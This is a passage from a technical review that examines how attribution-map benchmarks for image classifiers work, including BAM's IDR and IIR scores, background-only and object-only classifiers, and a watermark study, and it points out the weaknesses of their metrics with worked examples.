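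IDR counts how often the two averages are in the right order and ignores the size of the difference. A region that averages 0.80 with bamboo and 0.79 with the dog counts as correct, even though the dog is still bright in the map. IDR also never compares the dog with the rest of the scene in the same map, so a method can score 100% while ranking the dog above all the scenery around it.

A method that darkened every pasted object would also score 100%. The tester can detect this by running the same pairs through the object classifier, for which the expected order is reversed.

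### A larger trial

Li and colleagues repeated the test on their enlarged BAM, which has enough validation images to make sampling error negligible. They define IDR the other way round, as the share of pairs in which the object gets more attribution, so that lower is better. Subtracting their figures from 100% gives:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 99.5% | 99.4% |
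| Grad-CAM | 91.0% | 80.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 79.9% | 97.3% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.7% | 71.7% |

All five methods do much better than chance. The plain gradient ranks first on both networks. In Li and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM ranks second on ResNet-50 and fourth on VGG16, although they write that it fell back on ResNet-50. They may have meant that it fell further behind the plain gradient, since Yang and Kim had found the two about equal. Guided Backpropagation's score differs by 17 points between the networks, which is more than the gap between most of the methods. Li and colleagues also saw rankings change when they kept the network design and altered only its settings, and they doubt that a ranking from either version of BAM would hold on other data.

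The two definitions treat ties differently. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a region can average exactly zero in both images. Yang and Kim's formula counts such a pair as a failure, while the subtraction above counts it as a success. A method that gave zero to everything would therefore score 0% under Yang and Kim's formula and 100% under the subtraction. Ties should be reported in a separate column.

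### Does the dog matter less than the bamboo it covers?

IDR assumes that the object matters less to the scene classifier than the pixels underneath it. The assumption has a convenient property. Let s(dog), s(bamboo) and s(grey) be the class score when the region contains the dog, the original bamboo or a neutral grey, with the rest of the image unchanged. The bamboo contributes s(bamboo) − s(grey) and the dog contributes s(dog) − s(grey). The difference between these contributions is

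s(bamboo) − s(dog),

from which the grey has dropped out. The choice of fill, which causes so much trouble in deletion tests, makes no difference to the order. The tester only has to check whether the score rises when the bamboo replaces the dog.

Yang and Kim's evidence is that accuracy and confidence both rose when they removed the objects. The rise in accuracy was small and may not be stable. In an earlier version of the paper, where they called the benchmark BIM, they reported a slight fall, from 94.0% to 93.6%.

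The evidence from confidence is stronger because it concerns single images. The paper gives two figures for how often confidence rose, 79.5% in the table and 86.7% in the text. The table's figure is probably right, because the table lists 86.7% under the object classifier, so the figure in the text seems to come from the wrong column.

If 79.5% is right, the assumption lacks support in about one pair in five. Confidence stayed about the same on those images, so neither order would be clearly wrong, and a faithful method might be scored correct on about half of them by chance. Its IDR would then be near 90%. The plain gradient's 99.5% in the larger trial is hard to reconcile with that figure, although the networks and images were different. The plain gradient may give pasted objects low attribution whether or not they matter less than what they cover. A better test would measure the order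 for each pair, leave out the near ties, and count how often the attributions agree with the measured order.

A rise in confidence can also be tiny. The earlier version of the paper reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the classifier's outputs with and without the object. When the predictions agreed, the median was 7.7 × 10⁻⁸. Probabilities near 100% barely change even when the scores behind them do. With two classes, for example, reducing the margin between their scores from 16 to 15 gives a divergence of about 8 × 10⁻⁸. That one-point change could be large or small compared with what other parts of the image contribute, so the divergence doesn't show how much the object matters.

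### An object that counts against the scene

Removing the dog may raise the score either because it uncovers useful bamboo or because the dog was evidence against "bamboo forest". In the second case the dog matters to the classifier, so a map that highlights it isn't necessarily wrong.

A third image, with a grey shape in place of the dog, distinguishes between the two explanations. Suppose the "bamboo forest" score is 10 with the original scene, 9 with the grey shape and 7 with the dog. Relative to grey, the bamboo contributes 1 and the dog contributes −2. The table shows how three treatments of negative attributions would represent these contributions. In the last column, some of the dog's pixels support the class by 3 in total and others oppose it by 5.

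| Treatment | Covered bamboo | Dog, all pixels opposing | Dog, mixed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs kept | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Negative values set to zero | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Absolute values | 1 | 2 | 8 |

If the attributions keep their signs, the dog ranks below the bamboo in both cases, and the pair counts as correct. If absolute values are used, the dog ranks above the bamboo in both cases, and IDR counts the pair as a false positive. But a reader who takes brightness to mean influence in either direction would be right to conclude that the dog has more influence than the bamboo. Only a reader who takes brightness to mean support for "bamboo forest" would be misled. If the score with the dog had been 9, the same as with grey, a bright dog would be wrong on either reading.

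Yang and Kim kept only positive values, which makes IDR a test of false support. This is reasonable, but in the last column the dog fails the test even though it lowers the score overall, because its few supporting pixels outweigh the bamboo. Random errors in a map have the same effect, since discarding the negative errors leaves nothing to cancel the positive ones.

Negative evidence is common enough to matter. One attribution method assumes that an input contains no evidence against the class, but Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption failed on the tasks they studied. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) notes that a negative value may mean different things in different methods, and tries all three treatments on each method. An IDR study could also test each method with all three.

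Confidence has another drawback as a check on maps that explain logits. The softmax function converts the classifier's logits to probabilities that add up to 1, so evidence for one class lowers the probabilities of the others. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) illustrates this with a picture of a dog and a cat, where the cat's part of the image gets a low score for "dog" because it raises the probability of "cat". *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that even a feature that weakly supports a class can get a negative attribution when the map explains a probability.

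The same thing could happen in BAM. Say an image of a forest without a dog has a logit of 5 for "bamboo forest" and 3 for "corn field", and pasting in the dog raises these to 5.5 and 4.5. Confidence in "bamboo forest" drops from 88% to 73%, although its logit has gone up. BAM's gradient maps explain the logit, so a map that gave the dog more attribution than the bamboo would be correct, but IDR would count it as a false positive. Using the margin both for the map and to measure reliance avoids this contradiction.

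### The input independence rate

Unlike IDR, which tests whether attribution changes when it should, the input independence rate (IIR) tests whether attribution stays the same when the output does. It resembles input invariance, which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues define in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) as the requirement that changes which don't affect the model shouldn't affect the map either. They added a constant to the input data in a way that left the model unaffected, and many methods still produced misleading attributions. Yang and Kim use a visible object instead, which is more likely to mislead a reader.

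They begin with an image x and a picture of a dog, then adjust the dog's pixels by gradient descent. If δ is the change to the image and f gives the logits for all classes, the procedure minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η‖δ‖² + penalties.

The first term keeps the logits at their original values. The second, whose weight η Yang and Kim set to 0.01, rewards a large change to the pixels, because otherwise adding no patch would be optimal. The penalties discourage impossible pixel values and changes outside the dog's outline. The search starts from a dog, so the result still looks like one.

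In the paper's example, the output changes by 0.2, while its norm is 31.9. If 0.2 is the squared distance in the formula, the distance is about 0.45, or 1.4% of the norm. But the norm is a loose standard, because adding the same number to every logit changes the norm without affecting any prediction. Comparing the 0.45 with the effect of covering the same region in grey would be more informative. If grey changed the output by only 0.5, the patch's effect would not be negligible.

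The score is then

IIR = share of images in which |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ÷ g(x) < 10%.

Yang and Kim chose the 10% threshold by eye, as the point above which a person can see the difference in most methods' maps. The test set on PyPI has 100 bamboo forest scenes, each with and without a patch, and its classifier was trained only on scenes without pasted objects. IDR uses the scene classifier trained on composites, so the two scores come from different networks as well as different edits.

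For all methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, the dog's region failed the 10% test in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim conclude that these methods wrongly identified the region as important. The formula doesn't quite show this, because a region also fails if its attribution falls by more than 10%, but the sample maps support their conclusion. Many of the maps clearly highlight the dog, most strikingly those from Guided Backpropagation, which tends to pick out edges. A second measure, the average relative change in the region's attribution, ranked the methods in roughly the same order.

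Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply by pixel values, so a visible patch almost inevitably changes their maps. Yang and Kim take this as a reason to question the common practice of multiplying an attribution map by the image.

### Effects that cancel inside the patch

The arithmetic that supports IDR also supports IIR, but only for a region's signed total. If the patch and the original bamboo give the same score, they make the same net contribution relative to any fill, so the signed total should stay the same. The positive part can still change, because the procedure can keep the output unchanged by making the patch's positive and negative effects cancel.

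Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the two halves of the dog's region contribute 1 each. A patch changes these contributions to 5 and −3. The total is still 2, so the score doesn't change. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both give exactly these contributions. If the tester keeps the signs, the region's attribution stays at 2 and the methods pass. If the tester discards negative values, as Yang and Kim did, the attribution rises from 2 to 5 and the methods fail, even though the contributions they gave were correct. Some of the failures in the IIR trial may have happened for this reason.

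In the same example, the plain gradient has an advantage because its map consists of the weights, which are identical for every image. It would therefore pass with any patch, including one that changed the prediction. A real network's gradient does depend on the image, but Yang and Kim argue that attribution should stay constant because the model, and with it the gradient, is fixed while the image changes in a direction that doesn't affect the output. This reasoning fits the plain gradient better than it fits the other methods.

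A highlight on the first half of the patch is accurate, since that half does raise the score, but it can mislead a reader into concluding that the whole dog supports the prediction. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) includes cancelling features among the behaviours it tests. It pairs datasets with models whose workings are known, so the correct attribution for each feature is known in advance.

A tester can check a trained network for cancellation by adding each half of the patch separately. In the example, the first half alone raises the score from 2 to 6, and the second alone lowers it to −2. If neither the halves nor smaller pieces change the output much, a highlighted dog is much stronger evidence against the method.

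### The 10% threshold

IIR divides the change in attribution by the original attribution, so it allows larger changes in bright regions than in dark ones. A rise from 0.20 to 0.215 is 7.5% and passes, while a rise from 0.01 to 0.012 is 20% and fails. On a screen with 256 levels of grey, the first change is about four levels and the second is about half a level, which nobody could see. The threshold is meant to represent what people notice, but here it fails an invisible change and passes a larger one. If the original attribution is zero, the ratio is undefined.

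This affects some methods more than others. In Li and colleagues' maps for the ResNet-50 scene classifier, the object's region averages 0.261 with Grad-CAM and 0.019 with the plain gradient. If the regions in the IIR trial were similar, Grad-CAM could change by 0.026 and still pass, while the plain gradient could change by only 0.002. The threshold may therefore have helped Grad-CAM, but it can hardly explain the plain gradient's success.

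IIR also needs a control that Yang and Kim don't describe. A map of random noise would score close to 100%, because the average of several thousand random pixels is nearly the same every time. A noisy method can score well for the same reason. Testers could score random noise alongside the real methods. They could also add a second patch that changes the output, which a good method should respond to.

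### Three scores and two rankings

BAM's scores disagree mainly about the plain gradient:

| | MCS | IDR | IIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The classifier | Whether the object is there | Whether the patch is there |
| Expected attribution in the region | Higher in the classifier that needs the object | Lower with the object | Nearly the same |
| What the score records | Average size of the difference | How often the order is right | How often the change is under 10% |
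| Images in the main trial | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Best methods that produce maps | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and plain gradient | Grad-CAM and plain gradient |
| Plain gradient | Low | High | High |
| Random noise | About 0 | About 50% | Near 100% |

MCS and IDR disagree largely because MCS depends on the size of a difference, while IDR depends only on its direction. The plain gradient has low region averages, which keep the difference between the two classifiers small and so lower its MCS. It can still put nearly every pair of images in the right order, which gives it a high IDR.

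MCS is suited to checking whether retraining has stopped a network from using a shortcut, because that check also compares maps from two networks. Grad-CAM is the better choice if a person compares the maps by eye, because its differences are large enough to see. If a computer compares the region averages, the plain gradient's smaller differences may work just as well.

IDR is more relevant to someone who has one network and wants to avoid mistaking an irrelevant object for a reason behind its prediction. Yang and Kim recommend both Grad-CAM and the plain gradient for this. The larger trial supports the plain gradient on both networks, but Grad-CAM's advantage depended on the network, so anyone using Grad-CAM should repeat the test on the network design they intend to explain.

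IIR is useful for comparing maps of inputs that the network treats alike, such as a photograph before and after an edit that leaves the prediction unchanged. But it is the weakest basis for choosing a method, given the small trial, the possible cancellation and the missing control. Li and colleagues left it out of their larger study because they saw it as an extension of stability, which they measured as the largest change in a map when the image is slightly disturbed. A method can be stable in that sense and still highlight a dog that does not affect the output, because pasting in a dog is more than a slight disturbance.

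## Classifiers that depend wholly on the background, or not at all

BAM's scores all compare two attribution maps. If a tester knows that a classifier uses only the object or only the background, one map is enough, because all the attribution should fall inside a mask of that region.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tried to produce a network that uses only the background. They trained a small network to tell about 5,000 birds from the CUB collection from 5,000 dogs from a collection of pet photographs. It reached 94% accuracy on unmodified photographs. They then pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained the network again. The new network correctly classified 97% of test images that showed only sky or bamboo. The pictures of each background must have varied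 somewhat, because a balanced test on one sky image and one forest image could only give 0%, 50% or 100%.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the attribution maps with two reference masks. The plain mask is 1 everywhere on the background and 0 on the animal, so it gives every part of the background equal weight. But a network could distinguish blue sky from green bamboo using only one corner of the image. The weighted mask allows for this by multiplying the plain mask by the map that the same attribution method produces for the background without the animal.

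They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results. For a pair of windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂,

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] ÷ [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pictures with values from 0 to 1. Identical pictures score 1. The table gives the average over 190 images for ten of the fifteen methods:

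| Method | Plain mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.063 | 0.89 |

The other five methods score between 0.51 and 0.69 on the plain mask and between 0.83 and 0.85 on the weighted one. LIME and KernelSHAP hide random combinations of image segments and fit a simple model to the classifier's responses. VarGrad adds noise to copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average. PatternAttribution estimates which part of the input carries the signal and passes relevance back only for that part.

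Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods reveal the network's reliance on the background. They based this mainly on the weighted mask but said the plain mask gave similar evidence. The scores support this conclusion less well than they seem to.

### What a similarity of 0.6 means

For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues report that random noise scores about 0.000003. Noise is a weak baseline, because SSIM is very low between a grainy picture and a smooth one. A flat grey map scores much higher. Suppose the animal covers a fifth of the image and the map is 0.5 everywhere. SSIM is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.8 in the background windows and almost zero in the animal's windows. The average is about 0.64, or slightly less because some windows straddle the animal's outline. This map contains no information about the network or the image, but it would score higher than most of the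 methods in the table. A flat white map would score nearly 0.8, which is higher than all of them.

This also affects the usual reading of SSIM scores. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule of thumb that treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The paper justifies this rule by noting that unrelated pictures score near zero. By this rule, the flat grey map has moderate similarity to the plain mask.

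The very low scores of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad are misleading in the opposite direction. Squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels by absolute attribution, yet the scores of SmoothGrad and its squared version on the plain mask differ by a factor of ten. This is probably because squaring shrinks small values much more than large ones, which leaves most of the map nearly black after rescaling. For example, a flat window with a value of 0.2 has an SSIM of 0.38 with the white mask. Squaring lowers the value to 0.04 and the SSIM to 0.08.

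A nearly black attribution map raises a method's score on the weighted mask, because the map is itself part of the reference. Two flat windows with values of 0.002 and 0.005 have an SSIM of 0.93, even though one has two and a half times as much attribution as the other. This probably explains why VarGrad has the highest score on one mask and the second lowest on the other.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), one reviewer called measures such as SSIM ad hoc, and another asked how anyone could draw a conclusion from visual similarity. The objections are fair, but a control would answer much of them. Adebayo and colleagues could have scored the same methods on the same images with a network that relies on the animal. If the background-dependent network scored higher, the difference would be evidence that the maps reflect reliance. Their 2022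 study included such a control for other planted cues and found false alarms.

### Comparing a method with itself

Another problem with the weighted mask is that part of the reference comes from the method under test, so a high score mainly shows that the method is consistent. The background's attribution changes little when an animal is added, and the animal itself gets little attribution.

A method can do this without responding to the network at all. An edge detector marks the same bamboo stems whether or not a dog is in front of some of them, so its map matches the reference exactly outside the dog. Inside the dog, it marks edges where the reference is zero, and the match is poor. If the dog covers a fifth of the image, the edge detector scores about 0.8, which is within the range of the real methods. A method that always gave zero everywhere would score 1.

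Another experiment in the same paper supports this conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of an ImageNet network with random ones, starting from the top layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and three related methods hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. These five methods score between 0.80 and 0.85 on the weighted mask, about the same as the plain gradient's 0.83, so the mask evidently doesn't separate methods that depend on the whole network from methods that don't. The five methods may still detect reliance on sky or bamboo correctly, because lower layers may be enough to pick up such simple colours and textures, but the weighted mask can't show this either.

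A low score would have been more informative. If the network ignores the animal, pasting one in should not draw attribution towards it, so a method whose map changed a lot would be suspect. The weighted mask is therefore better for detecting bad methods than for confirming good ones.

### Whether the network ignores the animal

Both masks rely on the assumption that the animal has no influence on the output. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background is sufficient for classification, but not that the network ignores an animal when there is one. When Zhou and colleagues tested a network on images of this kind, it could also classify the animal alone.

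Adebayo and colleagues report one other accuracy for their network, also 97%, for animals on their usual backgrounds. Three invented networks show why this doesn't settle the matter. In all three, the background adds 3 to the score for its own class. The animal adds 0, 2 or 4 to the score for its own class, depending on the network. The table shows the margin in favour of the background's class.

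| Invented network | Empty background | Usual animal | Opposite animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the animal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses the animal less than the background | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Uses the animal more than the background | 3 | 7 | −1 |

All three networks classify every empty background and every usual pairing correctly. To tell them apart, a tester has to put a bird on bamboo or a dog against the sky, and Adebayo and colleagues report no such test. Accuracy was equal with and without animals, which is weak evidence that the animals added little. A network that used them should have corrected some of its errors on the empty backgrounds, but there were few errors to correct, and the animals also cover some of the background.

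Adebayo and colleagues filled this gap for the planted cues in their 2022 study. They added a cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to another class, then counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a network dependent on the cue if this happened more than 85% of the time. The equivalent test here is to move a correctly classified dog onto the sky and check whether the prediction changes to "bird".

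Even a perfect result on that test would not justify the masks. The invented network that uses the animal less than the background would switch every time, although the dog lowers the margin from 3 to 1. A correct map of this network for a bird on sky would give the bird two fifths of the total attribution, which is an error under both masks. Showing that the animal has almost no effect requires measuring how much the margin changes when the animal is replaced.

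### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether people could use the maps to spot a network that depends on backgrounds. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported some experience of machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether the network was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

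The study didn't use the birds-and-dogs network. Its networks were ResNet-50s that distinguished ten breeds of dog. For the background-dependent one, each breed had its own scene in training, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees. The ratings were:

| Maps shown | Normal network: median | Normal network: mean | Background-dependent: median | Background-dependent: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
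| Plain gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

When shown plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the background-dependent network clearly lower than the normal one. When shown Integrated Gradients maps, they rated it slightly higher, so those maps seem not to have helped. Integrated Gradients had the best similarity score of the fifteen methods on the plain mask. This is another reason not to use the similarity scores to measure how useful a map is, although the two results come from different networks and images.

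Participants firmly rejected networks that gave visibly wrong answers, such as one trained on random labels, and they usually cited the wrong answers as their reason. The background-dependent network, by contrast, could name the breeds correctly from the background, because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs. Most participants said that its maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the network. A person who sees a correct answer with an odd map may reasonably suspect the map.

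The design leaves some doubt about how much the maps contributed. As a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, participants could pick only one of the prepared reasons, so someone who had used both the predictions and the map had to choose between them or write their own answer. No group saw the predictions without maps. Adebayo and colleagues added such a group in their 2022 study of 200 participants, and it gave networks that relied on a planted cue a median rating of 4. Participants with SmoothGrad maps gave these networks a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The maps apparently made people more doubtful without persuading them to reject the network. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave a median as low as 2.

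### Shapes on backgrounds that don't predict the class

A classifier that uses only the object is easier to produce, because the designer can make the background useless for predicting the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape was either filled or outlined, which made six classes. Colour, size, angle and position were random. The backgrounds came from the same distribution for every class, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. Four networks of different designs reached about 99% accuracy. They could only have done this by using the shapes, so the reference mask covers only the shape.

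The argument is stronger than the one for birds and dogs, where both regions predicted the label, but it still doesn't show that the background has no effect on the output. A crowded scene may contain round hats and triangular roofs, which could lower the score of the correct class without often changing the prediction. A map that highlighted such a roof as evidence against "circle" would be right, but scoring it against the mask would count it as an error. A mask that covers only the line of an outlined shape also leaves out pixels that the network needs, because the network can tell an outlined circle from a filled one only by what is inside the line.

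Domeniconi and colleagues compared maps with masks by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, sums the products and divides by the product of the images' lengths as vectors. Scaling the map's overall brightness doesn't change the result, so the measure avoids the problem squared SmoothGrad had with SSIM. But it gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole shape, even if the network uses only part of it. If a network recognises a filled square by its corners, which make up a tenth of the square, a map that marks only the corners scores √0.1, or about 0.32. A uniform map of the whole image gets the same score if the square covers a tenth of the image.

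The study ran ten attribution methods on these images, but it used the results to rank evaluation measures rather than the methods. It ranked measures that need no mask by how closely they agreed with the masks. ARCC, a new measure, agreed best. It combines how steeply the class probability falls as pixels are removed from most to least important, how little of the image the map covers, and how little the map changes when it is recomputed on an image that shows only what it highlighted. Average Drop agreed least. It measures how much confidence the classifier loses when it is given only the highlighted part, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues used nearly flat maps to expose faults like this, and such maps would also have been a good check on SSIM.

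They then used ARCC to score the ten methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average scores over the four networks are 0.42 for LayerCAM, 0.40 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.39 for ShapleyCAM, 0.34 for ScoreCAM, 0.30 for Grad-CAM++, 0.28 for both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, and 0.20 or 0.21 for gradient times input, KernelSHAP and LIME. The first five methods are related to Grad-CAM and were computed here from an early layer with a fine grid instead of the usual last layer. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. The ranking depends heavily on the network. DeepLIFT ranks first on VGG11, with 0.54, and last on a Swin transformer, with 0.07.

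This ranking doesn't carry over to classifiers that use context. ARCC did well on images where all the useful evidence lay in a small shape, and it favours maps that cover little of the image. If a network uses the whole background, a correct map might cover 80% of the image. ARCC is the harmonic mean of three parts, and 80% coverage reduces one of them to 0.2, so even if the other two are perfect, the map gets 3 ÷ (1 + 1/0.2 + 1) = 0.43. A map that covers a tenth of the image can get 0.96. The background often helps to predict the class in ImageNet photographs, so some low-scoring methods may have been penalised for showing this.

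### Replacing black backgrounds with photographs

Shapes on plain backgrounds make the task easier for attribution methods as well as for classifiers. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) generated small black images with a white letter, a large white box and a small white box. They trained networks whose answer depended on only one of these objects, and verified this by testing every combination of objects, the check that the birds-and-dogs experiment lacks. They scored a map by the share of its total attribution that fell on the relevant object, and counted more than half as a success. On black backgrounds, most methods succeeded on average, except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and its older relative DeConvNet.

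Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks that used one object were still 99% accurate, but every method's worst-case score was now well below half. Random noise in the background also lowered the scores, but by less.

Black backgrounds probably inflate the scores of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black reference image, because both give black pixels no attribution regardless of the network. They lose this advantage when the background is a photograph. Object size also matters because the score uses total attribution, not the mean. The large box covers 100 of the image's 4,096 pixels, so it gets more than half of the total only if its average attribution is about 40 times the background's. A method could therefore give the box far more attribution per pixel than the stadium and still give it less than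 half of the total.

### Classifiers between the extremes

A method that always highlighted large areas of scenery would do well on birds and dogs, and one that always highlighted the most distinct object would do well on shapes, even if neither responded to the classifier. To rule this out, a tester has to run the same method on both a network that depends wholly on the background and one that ignores it, preferably with the same images, as BAM does.

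A method that passed both tests could still fail on a network that uses both regions. It might assign all its attribution to whichever region matters more. That is correct at either extreme, but if the object contributes 3.5 to the score and the background 2.5, the map would wrongly show no reliance on the background. The background gaps on ImageNet-9 and the accuracies on Waterbirds suggest that many trained networks use both regions, and for these networks a mask of ones and zeros is the wrong reference for either region.

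Some evidence suggests that the middle range is harder. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar also trained networks that combined several objects, for example by answering "yes" only if both boxes were present. The average share of attribution on the relevant objects fell for every method, mostly to below half. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods in their tests, highlighted nearly every object in the image whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have identified the rule from the maps. A user would face the same problem with networks that combine an object and its background, although these networks combined separate objects.

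*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses as its reference the fall in the model's output when part of the input is removed, which can take any value. The fall is measured on synthetic data in which removal leaves no artefacts. For composites, the measured reliance on each region can serve as the same kind of reference. If either region is enough by itself, as may be true of the birds and dogs, the tester should calculate this reliance from all four versions of the image.

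The birds-and-dogs set could be extended to test classifiers that depend partly on the background. A tester could train a series of networks with between 50% and 100% of the birds on sky and the same share of the dogs on bamboo, and measure how much each network relies on the animal and on the background. If the networks begin to rely more on the background than on the animal somewhere in the series, a sound method's maps should begin to rank the background above the animal at about the same point.

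## Telling reliance apart from visual prominence

A dog pasted into a bamboo forest stands out because it has a sharp outline, its colours rarely match the scene, and it appears to float among the stems. An attribution method that responds to these features will highlight the dog whether or not the classifier uses it. The method may therefore appear to pass or fail a composite test depending on whether the classifier uses the dog or the background.

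Suppose an object's attribution is its prominence plus its importance to the classifier, and that object A has a prominence of 3 and object B has a prominence of 1. Being important adds 1 to an object's attribution.

| Classifier | Attribution to A | Attribution to B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs only A | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| Needs only B | 3 | 2 | Wrong |

The method responds to importance in both classifiers, but too weakly to outweigh A's prominence. It would therefore seem sound if tested only on the first classifier and useless if tested only on the second. MCS compares A's attribution across the two classifiers, which subtracts the prominence and gives a positive score. This comparison isn't possible with only one classifier and one map.

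Some backgrounds, such as clear sky and calm water, contain few edges, so a method that favours edges may give them little attribution even if the classifier depends on them.

### Why edges and bright pixels attract attribution

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* how edges can appear in a map without any learning. Their example network slides one three-by-three filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby results are positive. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. The map therefore looks like the output of an edge detector even when the filter weights are random. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

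Methods that multiply the gradient by the image can make an object prominent for a second reason. If the gradient is random noise, the product is a noisy copy of the image, in which a bright object on a dark background is still easy to see. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, a bird's outline remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. But the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. Many studies take absolute values, which discards the signs, the part of these maps that changed most with the network.

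### A watermark with three roles in training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how much of a highlight comes from visual prominence and how much from what the network learned. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs, at 128 by 128 pixels, and made three training sets. In the class-linked set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale watermark. In the balanced set, half of each had it, and in the third set none did. The watermark was a logo with some text, covered 1,983 pixels and was up to 80% opaque. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points.

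They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. The class-linked networks had learned to use the watermark, since they scored 92.3% when the test images had the same link between watermark and class, but only 79.0% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The balanced networks scored between 88.6% and 89.2% on both of these test sets and on images without watermarks.

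Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark, using five methods: deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients at randomly chosen points between a reference and the image) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They took absolute values and divided the watermark pixels' mean attribution by the mean for the whole image, so a value of 2 means the watermark's pixels got twice the average. For comparison, they scored an edge filter's output and the raw image as if these were attribution maps. The results for cats are below, and those for dogs are slightly lower in nearly every case.

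| Method | Class-linked, no watermark in test image | Class-linked, watermark in test image | Balanced, watermark in test image | Never trained on watermark, watermark in test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.11 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.10 | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.17 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.01 | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
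| Edge filter | 1.07 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw image | 0.97 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio (measured by R²). Whether the watermark had been class-linked or balanced in training explained only 2% or 3%. Someone who saw a bright watermark in one of these maps could not have told whether the network had learned to use it to predict the class.

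The 3% figure somewhat understates how much the methods responded to training. It pools images with and without the watermark, and the large difference between the two groups inflates the total variation. For watermarked cat images alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. But most of the highlight appears even when the watermark isn't linked to a class. With Integrated Gradients, adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised the ratio by 0.78 in the class-linked networks and by 0.69 in the balanced ones.

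Clark and colleagues did not measure how much each network's output changed when they added the watermark, so the correct size of the difference is unknown. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark's pixels, for instance to correct for its effect on the fur underneath. This could raise the score at some pixels and lower it at others, and taking absolute values would count both as importance.

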